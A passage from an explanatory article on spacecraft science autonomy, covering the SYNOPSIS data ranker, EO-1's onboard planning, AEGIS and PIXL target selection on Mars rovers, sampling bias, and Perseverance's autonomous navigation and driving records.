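Combining the ranker with previews is attractive because it uses the same 200 Mbit and gives people a chance to find the ranker's mistakes. Retrieving a missed image would take another 60 Mbit from a later budget.

### How SYNOPSIS ranks data

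Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues (2025), in *A Flight-Ready Software Platform for Deploying Science Autonomy Onboard Spacecraft*, describe an onboard ranker called SYNOPSIS, which they developed at JPL. The task it addresses is a selection problem. Each data product i, such as an image or a spectrum, has a size sᵢ and an estimated value uᵢ. If xᵢ is 1 for a product the spacecraft sends and 0 for one it leaves, the aim is to

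maximise Σ uᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ sᵢxᵢ ≤ B

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. The simple version assumes that the total value is the sum of the items' individual values, which is wrong for near-duplicates because a second photograph of the same rock adds little to the first.

SYNOPSIS therefore needs two descriptions of every product, both from software written for the particular instrument. One is a science utility estimate, a single number that serves as uᵢ. The other is a diversity descriptor, a list of numbers that places the product among the others. In the microscope detectors for icy moons, for example, particle size and average speed are two of the nine numbers in the list. The software then multiplies each utility by a discount factor:

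dᵢ = (1 − α) + α(1 − maxⱼ sim(i, j))

Here sim(i, j) measures how similar product i is to product j, with 1 for identical descriptors and values near 0 for very different ones. The maximum is over every product j that the spacecraft has already sent or put on the list. Operators choose α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 only utility counts, while at α = 1 an exact duplicate scores zero.

The software adds the product with the highest uᵢdᵢ to the list, recalculates the discounts for the others, and repeats. Suppose product A has a utility of 1.0 and is already at the top. Product B has a utility of 0.9 and a similarity to A of 0.95, and product C has a utility of 0.5 and a similarity to A of 0.1. With α = 0, B comes next. With α = 1, B's score falls to 0.045 and C's to 0.45, so C comes next. B and C change order when α is about one half.

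This step-by-step method is light enough for a slow onboard computer, but it can miss the best combination of products. With 100 Mbit left, for example, it would select one 60 Mbit product worth 0.7 over two 50 Mbit products worth 0.5 each, leaving 40 Mbit unused even though the pair is worth 1.0. Ranking by utility per bit, which SYNOPSIS also allows, gives the same result here. Wronkiewicz and colleagues list variants of the knapsack problem among the methods they want to try next.

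Mission teams can add rules and constraints. A rule changes a product's utility based on the properties of that product or one other product. For example, a rule can raise the utility of a photograph when a second instrument finds something in the same rock. A constraint caps the data volume or the number of products from one instrument, so that a single camera cannot take up the whole transmission.

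### The test on Curiosity's data

The team tested SYNOPSIS on measurements the Curiosity rover had made at 11 sites over about ten sols. The rover's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock, determines the rock's composition from the light of the resulting plasma, and photographs the spot before and after. Curiosity can normally send all these data within a few sols, so the team imagined that a failing relay orbiter or a shortage of antenna time limited transmission. They used the normalised concentration of manganese oxide, a possible sign of past water, as the utility and eight other oxides as the diversity descriptor.

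The team compared SYNOPSIS with a queue that sends data in the order of collection. SYNOPSIS accumulated utility faster at both settings of α tested, and its lead was greatest when only the first 20 to 40 products could be sent. The gain in diversity was smaller and less consistent, and at α = 0 diversity was sometimes slightly worse than in the plain queue. At α = 1, the spectrum ranked third had less manganese than the fourth and fifth but a more unusual mix of other oxides, which is the kind of ranking the discount is meant to produce.

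The gain in utility is weaker evidence than it looks. The team measured success with the same manganese score that the software used for sorting, so a sorted list was almost certain to beat an unsorted one. The test shows that the software works as intended, but not that scientists would have preferred its choices. It also treated all products as equal in size, which removes the hardest part of the knapsack problem, and assumed that rock compositions were available on board, though people usually compute them on Earth. The plain queue is also a weak baseline, because current Mars rovers already sort their data into priority bins and empty the bins in order.

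SYNOPSIS runs within two widely used flight software frameworks and in a NASA spacecraft simulator. Its discount calculation becomes slow above roughly 100 data products. In 2025, the team was still planning trials on flight-like processors.

### Who sets the weights, and who would notice a mistake

To rank data, someone has to express scientific preferences as numbers. On MMS, the mission's objectives determine the categories and a range of scores for each, and the scientist on duty chooses a score within the range. For SYNOPSIS, scientists and programmers define the utility together, and the ground team can later adjust α, rewrite the rules or move a product to the front or back of the queue.

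Comparisons between instruments are the hardest to justify, because no common unit exists for a photograph and a chemical spectrum. In the Curiosity test, the team gave every photograph a utility of 0.1. Before any discount, a photograph of an ordinary rock outranked the spectrum of a rock with very little manganese. A rule raised a photograph's utility to 0.3 when a related spectrum scored at least 0.75. The team assumed both utilities, and a geologist interested in something other than manganese would have chosen different ones.

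The diversity term doesn't fully protect against a poor definition of utility. Because the software multiplies utility by the discount, a product with zero utility scores zero however unusual it is. A strange rock without manganese would stay at the bottom of the list at every setting of α, so the ranking can lose discoveries just as a filter can.

If a ranking places a dull image too high, scientists see the mistake when they receive the image and can lower the weight that promoted it. A valuable product ranked too low stays on board, and, as with a filter, people can find the mistake only if they have some information about the unsent data. On MMS, scientists regularly use the low-rate data to find many intervals that the onboard trigger passed over. SYNOPSIS saves its ranking as a text file with the utility and descriptor of every product. Sending this file to Earth would take little capacity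 and would show which products ranked low, but not whether the utility estimates were right.

In their paper on the microscope detectors, Wronkiewicz and colleagues propose requirements that would help with this. The spacecraft should send some raw data with its summaries, which should come from several methods with different assumptions so that disagreement between them can reveal an error. Estimates should include their uncertainty, and requests from people should take priority over the spacecraft's own ranking.

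A bad ranking can do harm even if all the data eventually arrive. A rover team uses the data it has received so far to decide whether to stay at a site or drive on. If the only spectrum showing high manganese is last in the queue, the rover may be a kilometre away by the time anyone sees that spectrum.

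## Choosing the next measurement on board

Filters and rankers work on data that the instruments have already collected. Spacecraft software can also use its analysis to choose the next measurement, for example by aiming a camera, a laser or an X-ray beam at something it detected in an earlier image. Mistakes then waste observing time and energy as well as downlink capacity. They can also lose an opportunity that won't recur, and a badly aimed laser could damage the rover that carries it.

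### Volcanoes, floods and ice from Earth orbit

JPL and its partners tested the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE) software piece by piece on NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite in 2003 and ran the complete system from 2004. The satellite orbited at 705 kilometres and could view a given place on three passes every 16 days. Its Hyperion camera recorded strips of land 7.7 kilometres wide and 42 kilometres long in 220 wavelength bands.

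Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, describe a typical run in which the satellite observes Etna, a volcano in Italy. The ground team sends a list of places to watch. The satellite photographs Etna, and onboard software searches the image for fresh lava. If it finds any, the satellite transmits the image, and the software can request a closer look at the eruption. If it finds none, it can discard the image and request the next place on the list. Each request is a goal, such as an image of a certain place, with no detailed commands.

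The classifiers had to be simple because ASE had only about 4 million instructions per second for all its work, several hundred times less than a desktop computer of the time. They could use 12 of Hyperion's 220 bands, and cloud detection used six of those. Most classifiers compared the brightness in a few bands with fixed limits.

| Classifier | What it measures | What counts as an event | Possible new goal |
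|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | Number of hot pixels in the infrared | More hot pixels than in an earlier image | Another image of the eruption |
| Flood | Areas of water and land, from ratios between bands | More water than in an earlier image | Images of neighbouring areas, to find the flood's extent |
| Ice | Areas of snow, water, ice and land | Freezing or thawing since an earlier image | Further images of the same area |
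| Cloud | Share of the image under cloud | Too much cloud | The same place again, or a different one |

In ground tests, clouds and heavy smoke could make the flood classifier fail, which matters because floods often come with bad weather.

### Fitting the new observation into the plan

Given a new goal, ASE's onboard planner, CASPER, looked for the next pass over the target and checked that the satellite could point at it and had enough power and free storage. It also scheduled the instrument's warm-up and calibration images. CASPER added the new activities to the existing plan and repaired the resulting conflicts, rather than searching through every possible plan.

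EO-1 made over 100 observations a week, each involving more than 78 activities. A detailed plan for the whole week would not fit in CASPER's 32 megabytes of working memory, so the planner scheduled the week in outline, with one science observation per orbit, and worked out the details only for the next 24 hours. Even so, each observation took about eight minutes to plan. Engineers saved computing time by fixing some intervals in advance, which made the plans less efficient. For example, they always allotted 60 seconds to a camera heater that needed 30 to 60.

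The execution layer, a program called SCL, expanded the plan into commands. Before passing on a command, it checked that the hardware was in the right state and that there was enough power. The original design had many more checks, but early flight tests showed that they delayed urgent commands. The camera switched on late and then stayed on too long, so the team simplified the checks. The satellite's own fault protection remained as a backup, and ASE ran on a separate processor from the one that controlled the spacecraft.

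The team handed over authority in stages. In *Operating the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, Sherwood, Chien and colleagues describe an October 2003 test in which CASPER received simple goals such as opening and closing the instrument cover. In April 2004, the software began to request new observations based on its own analysis. By the time of the later paper, it had run more than 200 of these trigger experiments, planned more than 2,000 images and become EO-1's standard planning software.

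Across the volcano, ice and flood work, EO-1 acquired 97,350 megabytes and returned 837, a 116-fold reduction against a target of tenfold. But this figure only measures how much data the satellite left out, and a classifier that missed most eruptions could have achieved an even larger reduction. Sherwood and colleagues report no rates of missed events or false alarms. They also value five years of the software at $115.5 million, of which $108 million is a notional value for extra science that assumes ASE made EO-1's images ten times as valuable. The remaining $7.5 million is better supported. The mission manager calculated that ASE and the accompanying automation of the ground system cut annual labour costs for ground operations from $2.5 million to $1 million.

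### Looking ahead within a single pass

EO-1 could follow up a detection only on a later orbit. That is soon enough for a lava flow, but clouds and storms can change completely by then. In dynamic targeting, a satellite looks ahead along its path, analyses the view on board, and decides what to image before it gets there. It can use this to avoid clouds that would block its view of the ground, or to find storms to image.

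The time available is the look-ahead distance divided by the satellite's speed. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.5 kilometres per second, so looking 500 kilometres ahead leaves about 67 seconds to take the first image, analyse it and turn the instrument.

The benefit depends on how many alternatives are within reach. If the instrument can point at any of k patches of ground, and each has a chance q of being cloudy, the chance that at least one is clear is

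1 − qᵏ

If each patch of ground has a two-thirds chance of being cloudy, a satellite that can only look straight down gets a clear view 33 percent of the time, while one that can choose among three patches could get one 70 percent of the time. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring patches tend to be cloudy together.

JPL has tested dynamic targeting in flight since 2025. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) lists it as one part of a larger demonstration that was due to run for three years from autumn 2024 and include up to 50 assets. In other parts, a detection by one spacecraft can direct another.

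### How AEGIS selects a rock

Mars rovers have a similar problem after every drive. The day's commands normally arrive in the morning. When the rover reaches a new place in the afternoon, it may have hours of light and enough energy for more work, but nobody on Earth has seen the rocks around it. The rover can still take wide panoramas, but Curiosity's ChemCam laser and SuperCam, its counterpart on Perseverance, need a precise target because each laser spot is about a millimetre across.

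JPL's AEGIS software selects targets for this idle time. It first chose targets for a camera on Opportunity in 2010, then for ChemCam from 2016 and SuperCam from 2022. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, and Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*, describe the process:

1. The rover takes a stereo image with its navigation cameras, in a direction that the team has specified.
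2. A program called Rockster finds sharp edges in the image and joins them into closed outlines, each of which may be a rock.
3. AEGIS computes properties of each outlined object, including its size, shape, brightness and distance.
4. It removes unsuitable objects, such as rocks that are too small for a row of laser points or beyond the laser's range of about 7 metres.
5. It ranks the rest by their similarity to a profile that the science team has set.
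6. It marks the centre of the best target, and the rover aims the laser there.

The whole run takes two and a half to seven and a half minutes on the rover's slow processor, according to JPL. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* describes an example from July 2016. Within minutes of finishing a 13-metre drive, Curiosity took the image, and its laser then hit a grid of nine points on a rock that met the team's criteria.

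A simplified formula shows how the ranking in step 5 could work. Suppose each property k of rock i has a value fₖ(i) between 0 and 1, the profile gives an ideal value gₖ, and wₖ is the importance of the property. The rock's distance from the ideal is then

D(i) = Σ wₖ |fₖ(i) − gₖ|

and the rock with the smallest D wins. Let the ideal be a brightness of 1 and a size of 0.5. Rock A has a brightness of 0.9 and a size of 0.1, and rock B has 0.6 and 0.5. If both properties have a weight of 1, B wins by 0.4 to 0.5. If brightness has a weight of 3, A wins by 0.7 to 1.2. The software sees the same rocks both times, and the weights, which come from people, determine the winner.

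Unlike ASE, which can add observations to the schedule, AEGIS chooses only the target. The team reserves the time and sets the laser's parameters in advance. After engineers installed AEGIS on Curiosity in October 2015, it at first only processed images and selected targets. The team let it fire the laser after months of checks.

In a second mode, people choose the target and AEGIS corrects only the aim. The rover's pointing is uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or 10 millimetres at a distance of 5 metres, so it can miss mineral veins, some of which are less than 5 millimetres wide. AEGIS finds the vein in a close-up image and adjusts the direction. Francis and Estlin report that this improved the aim in every run up to March 2018.

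The laser can damage the rover, and sunlight can damage the instrument's telescope. AEGIS therefore rejects targets too close to the rover's own hardware or to the Sun's position in the sky. It also blocks a measurement if the rover or its arm has moved since AEGIS selected the target. The rover's flight software checks every command again, and Francis and colleagues found that no AEGIS operation on Perseverance had ever triggered this second layer of protection.

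AEGIS sometimes selects a poor target or finds none. Perseverance's default profile favours pale outcrop, because bedrock is usually paler than the loose soil around it. Where there is no outcrop, AEGIS often finds a loose rock instead. But if the loose rocks are few, small and dark, it may select a patch of pale soil between them that Rockster has outlined by mistake. Another time, the rover ended a drive on a slope with its camera facing the afternoon Sun, and AEGIS found no usable target. On later drives in that campaign, the team aimed the camera so that it would usually point away from the west.

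### The evaluation on Curiosity

The best-known result comes from Raymond Francis and his collaborators in *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017). Over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS selected the material the scientists most wanted more than 93 percent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 percent without intelligent targeting. Every observation also produced usable chemical data. For the longer period from sol 1343 to sol 2830, JPL reports a success rate above 86 percent, compared with less than 20 percent for blind pointing.

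Accounts of the 2017 evaluation also give a rise from 256 to 327 per sol, but they differ on the unit. Wronkiewicz and colleagues use "collections", while The Verge Today's *Nasa mars curiosity rover aegis chemcam laser rocks* uses laser firings. The unit is almost certainly laser firings. By July 2016, about 1,400 sols into the mission, ChemCam had fired more than 350,000 shots at some 1,400 targets, according to JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Can Choose Laser Targets on Its Own*. That averages about 250 shots per sol, but only one target. JPL's account of AEGIS also counts shots, but gives a slightly smaller rise, from 255 to 311 per sol.

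At 250 shots per target, 71 extra shots per sol amount to about two more targets a week. AEGIS may not account for all of them. The Verge Today reports 52 uses after drives between May 2016 and April 2017, roughly 325 sols. If each use meant one typical target, AEGIS added about 40 shots per sol, little more than half the increase. The rest could come from runs with several targets or from people planning more observations. Comparing averages before and after the software's introduction can't separate these causes.

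Later use of AEGIS is better evidence that scientists find it worthwhile. By 11 May 2026, it had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. During one 83-sol stretch in which Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometres, Francis and colleagues counted 112 laser targets, half chosen by AEGIS and half by people. Driving took up so much time that 12 of the 48 command plans had only AEGIS targets.

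Speed is another advantage. In *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks*, SuperCam's principal investigator, Roger Wiens, explained that results from right after a drive can alert the team to an unusual composition before the rover moves on. The results can also justify leaving. In one case, measurements of AEGIS targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the rover drove away without spending time on a sample.

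### Measuring longer where the rock is interesting

AEGIS selects a rock by its appearance, before any instrument has measured its chemistry. PIXL, an instrument on Perseverance's arm, responds to the chemistry it measures. It moves a narrow X-ray beam from point to point across a small area of rock and identifies elements by the X-rays they give off. It typically spends 10 seconds on each point. With adaptive sampling, PIXL applies a rule to the first spectrum and, if the point looks interesting, stays there for 40 seconds in total.

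The longer measurement reduces random noise. If the detector counts N X-rays, the typical random error is √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N. Measuring for four times as long gives four times the counts and doubles the ratio. A scan of 2,000 points takes 5.6 hours at 10 seconds per point and would take 22 hours at 40 seconds. If only ten points contain a rare mineral, lengthening just those measurements to 40 seconds adds five minutes.

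*Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes PIXL's adaptive sampling as the first autonomous decision based on real-time analysis of composition. The team wrote the rules on Earth, using spectra of rocks that Perseverance had already measured. Some rules mark the region of a ternary diagram where a mineral of interest falls. The diagram is a triangle in which a point's position shows the proportions of three components. Other rules come from machine learning and respond to a high concentration of a particular compound. Ground simulations reproduced the instrument's behaviour on Mars exactly, so engineers can test new rules on old scans.

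The rules reliably triggered longer measurements for carbonates and phosphates. According to the review *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the extra time changed some estimates of the main elements in phosphates but improved the estimated composition of carbonates very little. It also removed false signs of zinc and yttrium in an area containing spinel, a metal oxide mineral. Many triggers of a rule for copper came from diffraction, in which the rock's crystal structure scatters X-rays into the detector and imitates an element's signal.

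Each scan has a limited allowance of long measurements. PIXL must decide at each point whether to take one before scanning the rest, so ordinary points early in the scan can use up the allowance before the beam reaches a better one. A stricter rule would save time for later points but miss weaker signals. Setting the threshold of a data filter involves the same tradeoff.

### Whether this counts as scientific judgement

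These systems make choices that nobody on Earth has reviewed, and some have led to discoveries. AEGIS picked the rock in which ChemCam measured its highest chlorine concentration up to that time. On Perseverance, AEGIS chose the target where silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system, in which hot water had altered the rock, was first detected in Jezero crater. But AEGIS ranked those rocks by features such as size and brightness, without any data on their chlorine or silica content. It aimed the laser at a suitable rock when there would otherwise have been no measurement, and scientists recognised what the result meant.

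The criterion also came from scientists, so the 93 percent measures how often the software delivered what they had asked for. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from the quality of discoveries. Wronkiewicz and colleagues, who build such software, argue against claiming that it reaches scientific conclusions.

The comparison with 24 percent also doesn't show that AEGIS chooses as well as a geologist, because 24 percent is the figure for blind pointing. Blind pointing is the right baseline for deciding whether to use the software after a drive, when no geologist has seen the site. A comparison with human judgement would be harder to set up. Wang and colleagues point out that the people would need the same images and the same time as the software, without any later data. For instance, geologists could receive one navigation image and seven minutes to pick a rock, and colleagues who didn't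 know which targets came from the software could rate the choices. The even split of Perseverance's 112 targets can't substitute for such a test, because people and software chose at different times and places.

Some experimental software gets closer to scientific reasoning. Dobrea (2025) applied a "hypothesis map" to geological exploration with Zoë, a rover on Earth. Scientists gave the rover a set of possible geological explanations. The rover analyzed spectra to update the estimated likelihood of each explanation at different places, and the updated map guided where it went next. Wang and colleagues report that this approach increased the amount of data collected per command cycle, although people supplied some measurements from handheld instruments.

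In the same trial, Zoë repeatedly identified kaolinite, a clay mineral that can form in hot springs or through ordinary soil formation. The scientists' table of interpretations left out soil formation, so during the first field season the software consistently attributed the clay to hot water. More measurements of the same kind could not have corrected the error, because the table didn't include the right explanation. The team concluded that another round of updates between scientists and rover would have exposed the omission.

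### Selected targets are a biased sample

When software is good at finding one kind of rock, its targets are a poor guide to the terrain as a whole. Suppose preferred bedrock covers 24 percent of the ground and contains 10 percent magnesium oxide, while everything else contains 5 percent. The true average is

0.24 × 10 + 0.76 × 5 = 6.2 percent

If 93 percent of the targets are bedrock, their average is

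0.93 × 10 + 0.07 × 5 = 9.7 percent

Measuring more targets would not reduce this error, because the new ones would have the same bias. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that when robotic vehicles use their own chlorophyll readings to choose where to sample the ocean, this directed sampling doesn't by itself produce an unbiased map.

Statisticians can correct for selection by giving more weight to targets that were unlikely to be chosen. If target i had a probability πᵢ of selection and a measured value xᵢ, the corrected average is

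Σ(xᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

In the example, 7 of every 100 targets would then carry 76 percent of the weight, so a few odd readings could distort the result. The correction also fails for targets that could never be selected, such as pebbles too small for the laser pattern.

How much the bias matters depends on the question. Francis and Estlin report that the extra ChemCam targets helped studies of how materials vary along Curiosity's route. If a study compares bedrock with bedrock, a steady preference for bedrock does little harm and provides more closely spaced measurements. But the same targets would be a poor basis for estimating how much of the crater floor is bedrock. Satellites that avoid clouds have a similar problem, because their images underrepresent events that tend to happen in cloudy weather, such as floods.

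Geologists are biased too, since they also prefer interesting rocks. The software's bias is easier to study than theirs because researchers can rerun a fixed profile on the same images and see what it passes over. PIXL largely avoids the problem because it measures every point in the scan for at least 10 seconds, so the map is complete and only its precision varies. Noise may trigger the rule by making a point's first reading too high, but that reading makes up only a quarter of the 40 seconds, so the final result contains a quarter of the original error.

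A team using AEGIS could aim some observations at random places within the laser's reach. If one observation in ten were random, the share of preferred material in the example would fall only from 93 to 86 percent, and scientists would gain a small, unbiased sample to compare with the rest.

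## Driving between waypoints

People on Earth choose a rover's destination and normally mark the route with waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up its next instructions. The rover's software finds the path between them. Waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to Buntz (2026) in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. In December 2025, a general-purpose AI model wrote the waypoints for two Perseverance drives.

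Planners have orbital images of the whole route, but the sharpest have a resolution of only 25 centimetres, according to Verma, Maimone and colleagues in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*. A boulder about 35 centimetres wide would cover a pixel or two in such an image. Perseverance avoided a boulder of that size on sol 854, as an animation in Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* shows. The rover's cameras show small rocks clearly, but only nearby, and the pictures from a drive reach Earth too late for planners to steer the rover.

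Planners also draw keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter, because Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, detects hazards by their shape. NASA describes it as very good at finding large rocks and steep slopes, but it doesn't detect sand, so planners mark sandy areas on the rover's map. Sand can end a mission, and after Spirit got stuck in soft soil in 2009, NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

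### From Sojourner to Curiosity

Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover, drove 104 metres in 83 sols in 1997, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues in *Roving on the Edge*. It had limited hazard detection and stopped every 13 centimetres, as Mars Daily's *Autonomous systems help NASA's Perseverance do more science on Mars* reports.

Spirit and Opportunity ran the first version of AutoNav. Each rover took stereo images, analysed the terrain, chose an arc, drove along it and stopped before repeating the process. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* gives the distance between stops as half a metre. A single computer did all the processing, so autonomous drives were much slower than drives along a path sent from Earth.

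That helps explain why planners used AutoNav so little. Spirit and Opportunity covered about 5 percent of their total distance with it, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026). Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives 6.2 percent for Curiosity, which landed in 2012.

Curiosity's software also has trouble where rocks lie close together, because its simplified hazard assessment ignores which way the rover is facing. The rover is longer than it is wide, so the software has to allow for its full length in every direction and rejects gaps that the rover could drive through lengthwise. JPL contrasts this with Perseverance's assessment, which accounts for orientation and so lets the rover cross much denser rock fields and sometimes straddle a moderate hazard.

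### How Perseverance finds a path

The part of AutoNav that plans Perseverance's path is Enhanced Navigation, or ENav. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The navigation cameras take a stereo pair, two images of the same ground from slightly different positions.
2. Software calculates the distance to points in the images and adds them to a height map, a grid that stores one height for each patch of ground.
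3. ENav generates about 1,700 candidate paths within 6 metres of the rover.
4. It ranks them with a quick estimate of how good each one is.
5. It runs a slower and stricter safety check on the best-ranked paths, usually only a handful, until one passes.
6. The rover drives a short way along that path while the software prepares the next move.

If no path passes, the rover stops and reports that it found none.

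The first two steps use triangulation. If the cameras are a distance b apart, f is their focal length in pixels, and a rock appears δ pixels further left in one image than in the other, its distance is

Z = fb/δ

A small error Δδ in matching the two images causes a distance error of about Z²Δδ/(fb), so the error is four times as large for a rock twice as far away. This is one reason to plan in short moves. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), ENav looks up to 15 metres ahead.

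Engineers call the height map "2.5D" because it can't represent an overhang, where one patch of ground has two heights. When ENav compares routes, it checks each wheel separately against the map. It also accounts for the keep-out zones and any "keep-in" areas that planners have drawn.

### Why the safety check errs towards refusal

The safety check in step 5 is a program named Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). Perseverance's six wheels are on a jointed suspension, so the height and tilt of its body depend on where every wheel comes to rest. Simulating this exactly along many paths would take a lot of computing. As Momennasab describes, ACE instead estimates the lowest and highest positions each wheel could have and tests whether the rover would be safe in the worst case.

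The gap under the rover's belly shows how this works. Let b be the height of the belly above the wheels' points of contact, h(min) the lowest height those points could have, and r the height of a rock between the wheels. The smallest possible gap is

c(min) = b + h(min) − r

As an invented example, suppose b is 60 centimetres, the ground under the wheels is between 0 and 15 centimetres high, and the rock is 45 centimetres high. The gap would be 22.5 centimetres with the wheels at the middle of that range, and 15 centimetres in the worst case. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) gives Perseverance's current minimum as 20 centimetres, so ACE would reject this path even though the rover would probably clear the rock.

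This caution makes sense because the two possible errors have very different costs. If p is the chance that a path strands the rover, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of refusing the path, driving on is worthwhile only when

p < c/L

If refusing to drive loses one sol and getting stranded would lose 2,000 sols of future work, driving is worthwhile only if the probability of getting stranded, p, is below 1 in 2,000. The team therefore treats most "no path" stops as normal, since the rover has avoided an obstacle nobody knew about. The team expects an autonomous drive to end when its time runs out.

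The drawback is that ENav misses routes that a person would find. *MLNav* (2022), which proposes an improved planner, rates ENav far below human drivers on complex terrain, where it often finds no path even when one exists. Human planners may then direct the rover past the difficult part themselves and let ENav continue beyond the ground they can see. Hard terrain also slows the software down, because ACE has to work through the rest of the list when the best-ranked paths fail.

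Some researchers have tried to improve the ranking without changing the safety check. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) introduces two rules of thumb for sorting the paths before ACE examines them. In simulated trials, a learned ranking model reduced computation, and the rover completed at least as many drives as without it. If the model ranks a dangerous path first, ACE can still reject it, so the model's mistakes mostly cause delays. This wouldn't help with a hazard that ACE can't detect, such as sand.

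### Processing images while driving

On Perseverance, a second computer processes images for driving. It has the same slow RAD750 processor as the main computer, plus a chip with circuits configured for this work. Verma and colleagues report that it takes only milliseconds to complete stereo processing and visual odometry, which measures how far the rover has actually moved. The software can therefore plan the next move while the wheels are turning.

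Suppose the rover drives a distance s at speed v and needs a time τ to plan its next move. Its average speed is

s/(s/v + τ) if it stops to plan, or s/max(s/v, τ) if it plans while driving

A rover that takes 12 seconds to drive half a metre, then stops for 60 seconds to plan its next move, covers 25 metres per hour. Cutting the planning time to 6 seconds raises this to 100 metres per hour, and planning while driving raises it to 150. These times are illustrative, but they show why faster processing and planning while driving both matter.

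On Mars, Perseverance has averaged about 93 metres per hour when avoiding hazards by itself and 82 when following a path sent from Earth. Planners may use the two modes on different terrain and for drives of different lengths, so these averages don't prove that autonomy is faster, but they do suggest that it no longer slows the rover much. In 2023, Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time that earlier NASA rovers would have needed, by JPL's estimate.

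### Choosing the degree of autonomy for each drive

Planners can set how much freedom the rover has on a drive by choosing one of four modes. The table uses figures from Maimone and colleagues for the mission up to sol 1710 (11 December 2025). The shares total slightly less than 100 percent.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total | Longest in one sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Steers around detected hazards and keep-out zones | 31.86 km | 75.28% | 403 m |
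| GUARDED | Checks the terrain, but stops at a hazard | 0.26 km | 0.61% | 39 m |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers around keep-out zones only | 0 km | 0% | Never used |
| UNGUARDED | Follows the path from Earth | 9.91 km | 23.42% | 93 m |

In UNGUARDED mode, the rover can still take images and build a map of the terrain, but it doesn't use the map to change its path. This explains why Maimone and colleagues can report that the rover has done over 90 percent of its driving autonomously, while their table lists only 75.28 percent in the hazard-avoiding mode.

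The same team's earlier paper defines the larger figure. Verma and colleagues count a drive as autonomous if it was in AVOID_ALL mode, in GUARDED mode, or in UNGUARDED mode with terrain mapping switched on. Up to sol 1265, the sum was

75.08 + 0.61 + 15.31 = 91.0 percent

The later table doesn't split the UNGUARDED distance by whether mapping was on. For the total with mapping on to exceed 90 percent again, mapping must have been on for at least 14 of the 23 UNGUARDED percentage points, much as before. The team also writes in its ENav paper, which is quoted in IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video Of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive On Mars*, that about 90 percent of the distance "used ENav to evaluate the terrain".

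The software has evaluated the terrain on about 90 percent of the distance and has been free to choose the path on about 75 percent. Press accounts often don't distinguish between the two figures. In The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*, project manager Steven Lee gives 90 percent as the share of drives done autonomously, "with no human intervention", but that includes about 15 percent of the distance where people had chosen the exact path. The 75 percent figure better measures how much path-finding people have handed over to the software.

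The comparison with older rovers holds under either definition. It isn't clear which one Curiosity's 6.2 percent is based on, but even the 75 percent figure is about twelve times as high.

### The distance records

On 19 June 2025 (sol 1540), Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the longest drive by any rover in one sol. Perseverance's previous record was 347.7 metres, and Opportunity's best, from 2005, was 219 metres. The drive took about 4 hours 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The rover was in AVOID_ALL mode for all but about 8 metres.

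Much of the team's preparation went into gaining driving time. The team started the drive as soon as the motors were warm enough. It allowed for the tilt of the ground, which affects when the Sun shines into the cameras, so that the rover could continue until late in the day. Partway through, the rover had to use the Sun's position to correct its estimate of its orientation, which works only when the Sun is low enough. The team scheduled the correction late enough in the afternoon that the rover didn't have to stop and wait.

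On 11 October 2026, sol 2006, an ordinary drive of 91.31 metres brought Perseverance's total to 45.22 kilometres (JPL's *Perseverance Navcam Image Marks Record Drive*, 2026). The rover passed Opportunity's 45.16 kilometres and set the distance record for any vehicle on another world, as CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world* (2026) also reports.

Perseverance needed five and a half years, compared with nearly 15 for Opportunity. Autonomy is only part of the reason. Opportunity depended on solar power, while Perseverance has a plutonium power source and a mission plan that calls for long drives between sampling sites. Engineers originally designed Perseverance to travel up to 20 kilometres.

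The totals also depend on what JPL counts. Maimone and colleagues give 42.3 kilometres for 11 December 2025, which is commanded distance. The public total for that date was 39.96 kilometres, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed A Marathon On Mars*, and the record uses the public total.

### Steep slopes, dense rocks and loose soil

For two months in 2024, from sol 1096 to sol 1159, Perseverance couldn't drive autonomously. It had reached terrain where rocks were closer together and some slopes exceeded 16 degrees, the steepest tilt that ENav would accept. Engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand dunes. The limit had hardly mattered during three years on the floor of Jezero crater, where Perseverance could drive autonomously nearly everywhere.

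The terrain was passable, since planners guided the rover through it themselves. The safety margins were too wide for it and slowed driving for two months. The team then formed a group to reconfigure ENav. After simulation studies, the group raised the tilt limit and made other changes to the software and its settings. Verma gives the current limit as 24 degrees.

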